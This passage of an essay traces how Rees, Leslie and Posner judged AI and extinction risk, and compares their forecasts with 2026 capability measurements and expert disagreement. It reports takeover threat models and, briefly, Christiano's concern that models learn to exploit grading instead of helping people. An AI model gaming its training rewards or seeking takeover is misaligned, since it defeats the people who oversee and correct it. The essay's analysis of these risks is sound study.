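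In the book, Rees also moved the transition away from Earth. He expected settlers on Mars to redesign themselves first, because they would need to survive there and would be out of reach of regulators. He "certainly wouldn't wish for" such rapid changes on Earth. Hanson thought the distance was false comfort, because most economic activity will stay on Earth until the planet fills up, and any change that makes a mind more capable will give its owners an advantage here as well as on Mars. Hanson's argument seems stronger. Rees himself had said in 2015 that no country could enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide, and that whatever someone can do, somebody somewhere will do. If that is true of biotechnology, it is hard to see why regulation on Earth would hold back machines.

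On the nearer dangers, the biological threat still came first in 2018, and AI appeared mostly as something for people to misuse. CSER published extracts from a newspaper interview about the book, in which AI stands beside cyberattacks and new viruses as a technology that lets a small group do worldwide damage. This fits AI into the pattern that had worried Rees since 2003, where the danger lies in the person holding the tool. He worried too about ordinary uses, and wrote that people whom an algorithm sends to prison or recommends for surgery should be able to see its reasons and challenge them. (Hanson replied that credit ratings and many medical decisions were already just as opaque.)

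### Rees's statements since 2022

Rees told the New Statesman (2022) that this is the century in which humans seem likely to "transition from flesh and blood towards electronic entities". In 2013 he had allowed a few centuries for superhuman robots. The two forecasts are compatible, since a transition can begin long before it ends, but in 2022 he put more emphasis on this century.

A year later Rees signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other signatories included Tallinn, Kurzweil, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. This is the closest he has come to ranking AI equally with disease as a threat. An undated podcast summary on CSER's website goes a little further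 and says he counts AI among the foremost existential risks, but those are the interviewer's words.

Rees's later remarks, by contrast, played down the risk of an AI takeover. In a short film that Kundu introduced in *TL;DR Shorts* in late 2024, Rees called the excitement about AI exaggerated and said he worried about systems going wrong, not about a superintelligence taking over. In a later interview for the podcast *Keen On America*, after Hinton had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Rees said he was "very skeptical" of a takeover. He was more afraid of engineered pathogens and of failures in the networks that run electricity and the internet, after which society might collapse in "two or three days". He thought a catastrophe in the next ten or twenty years was perhaps more likely than ever before, but not mainly because of AI.

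Rees could doubt that AI will take over and still honestly sign a statement about extinction from AI, because the statement gives no probability and no mechanism. He had argued for twenty years that even a very unlikely disaster deserves attention if it could kill everyone, so a small chance would be enough to justify his signature. He may also have become less worried between 2023 and 2025, or have signed mainly to support the cause. His signature does not show that he thought machines were likely to kill us, and his own account in the interview is better evidence of what he believes than a sentence somebody else wrote.

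Of the three possibilities Rees has considered, he worries most about fragile systems. Leslie had also feared failing networks in 1996. Rees worries much less about a hostile AI takeover, and he looks forward to machine successors in space.

The last of these became more prominent in August 2025, when The Trajectory released its episode *Martin Rees*. The episode's full title attributes to Rees the view that if machines are conscious, "we should step aside". Daniel Faggella, the host, summarised Rees as believing that humanity is a stepping stone to minds that design their own successors, and that losing the chance to start this process would be a greater tragedy than losing our species. Faggella runs a series about worthy successors and may have put the view more strongly than Rees did, but his summary agrees with what Rees wrote in 2015 and 2018, and with his 2003 remark that nobody would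 want to cut off the post-human potential.

Rees's views on the far future have changed least. On the present danger from AI, he has moved from mild interest to a public warning and back to doubt, though he has mostly continued to rank biological threats above AI.

### Leslie's 2010 article

In the abstract of *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (Leslie, 2010), published in the journal *Philosophy*, Leslie named germ warfare and environmental collapse as possible causes, "or many another factor". That phrase could include computers, which he had listed in 1996 and 1999, but the abstract does not name them.

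An abstract has room for only a couple of examples, so the omission doesn't prove that Leslie had stopped worrying about machines. But he had made much the same choice in 2002. In both years he cited disease and environmental damage to persuade readers that extinction was a real possibility. His fear of computers seems never to have been as firm as his fear of those two.

Leslie's main interest was still the doomsday argument. He now estimated that if humanity spreads across the galaxy, perhaps one in 100,000 of all humans will have lived as early as we do, compared with one in ten million in his 1996 book. Even with the new proportion, applying Bayes's rule to his old 5 percent risk of early extinction still raises it to 99.8 percent.

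Leslie concluded more mildly that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high", and acknowledged that how to apply the principle was controversial. He had likewise ended the abstract of his 1999 report by saying that people might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. He also kept one of the stranger entries from the 1996 list, the danger from philosophers who see no tragedy in human extinction. This concern had been the most distinctive part of his worry about machines, because he feared researchers with a mistaken theory of value. In 2010 he was still arguing against that theory, but no longer in connection with machines.

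### Posner after *Catastrophe*

Posner left intelligent machines out of his 2008 chapter on public policy, an obvious place to return to them. This is unsurprising, since he had thought the robots were decades away, but it is weak evidence that he had reconsidered them and reached the same conclusion.

By 2008, Posner's figures for asteroids and the collider were four years old and had hardly needed revising. But a judgement that something is decades away goes out of date as time passes, even if its author never changes it.

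### The books' timing and AI in 2026

The AI researchers whom Leslie cited in 1996 expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Posner thought in 2004 that superintelligent robots were decades away, and Rees thought in 2013 that they could take a few centuries.

The best measure of how these forecasts have fared is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using tasks that mostly involve software. It times how long a skilled person needs for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate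 continued, it would reach a working month, about 170 hours, in less than ten months.

METR also found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. A superintelligence would have to be far better than people at nearly all mental work, and these tasks are only part of that. Still, the researchers Leslie cited look sensible and perhaps too cautious, with more than seventy years of their century left. Rees's estimate of a few centuries now looks much too long. Posner's estimate has held up in the narrow sense that two decades passed without superintelligent robots. The progress since then has come in software, which he thought was the remaining obstacle.

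In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off the kind of intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965, and urged governments to act (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). Rees wrote about the idea in 2003 but later joined those who doubt where it leads.

Experts in 2026 disagree sharply about whether machines that surpass people in ability would also take over from them. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, as saying that there is a high risk of a takeover within three years. He fears that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, so that they learn to exploit the grading. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect rapid progress, but think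 that people and organisations will change slowly and that this will limit how quickly AI has effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to work out the odds that AI will kill off humanity. People in the industry offer personal guesses, called p(doom), but some mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. Rees's fifty-fifty estimate confused readers in the same way in 2003. METR's figures show that the machines are improving quickly, which makes a takeover easier to imagine, but they do not show what the machines will try to do.

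The disagreement matters most for Posner's advice to prepare for the worst dangers in the decades before they arrived. Most of that time has gone if Christiano is right, but more of it is left if Kapoor and his colleagues are. Kapoor and his colleagues also want preparation now, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.
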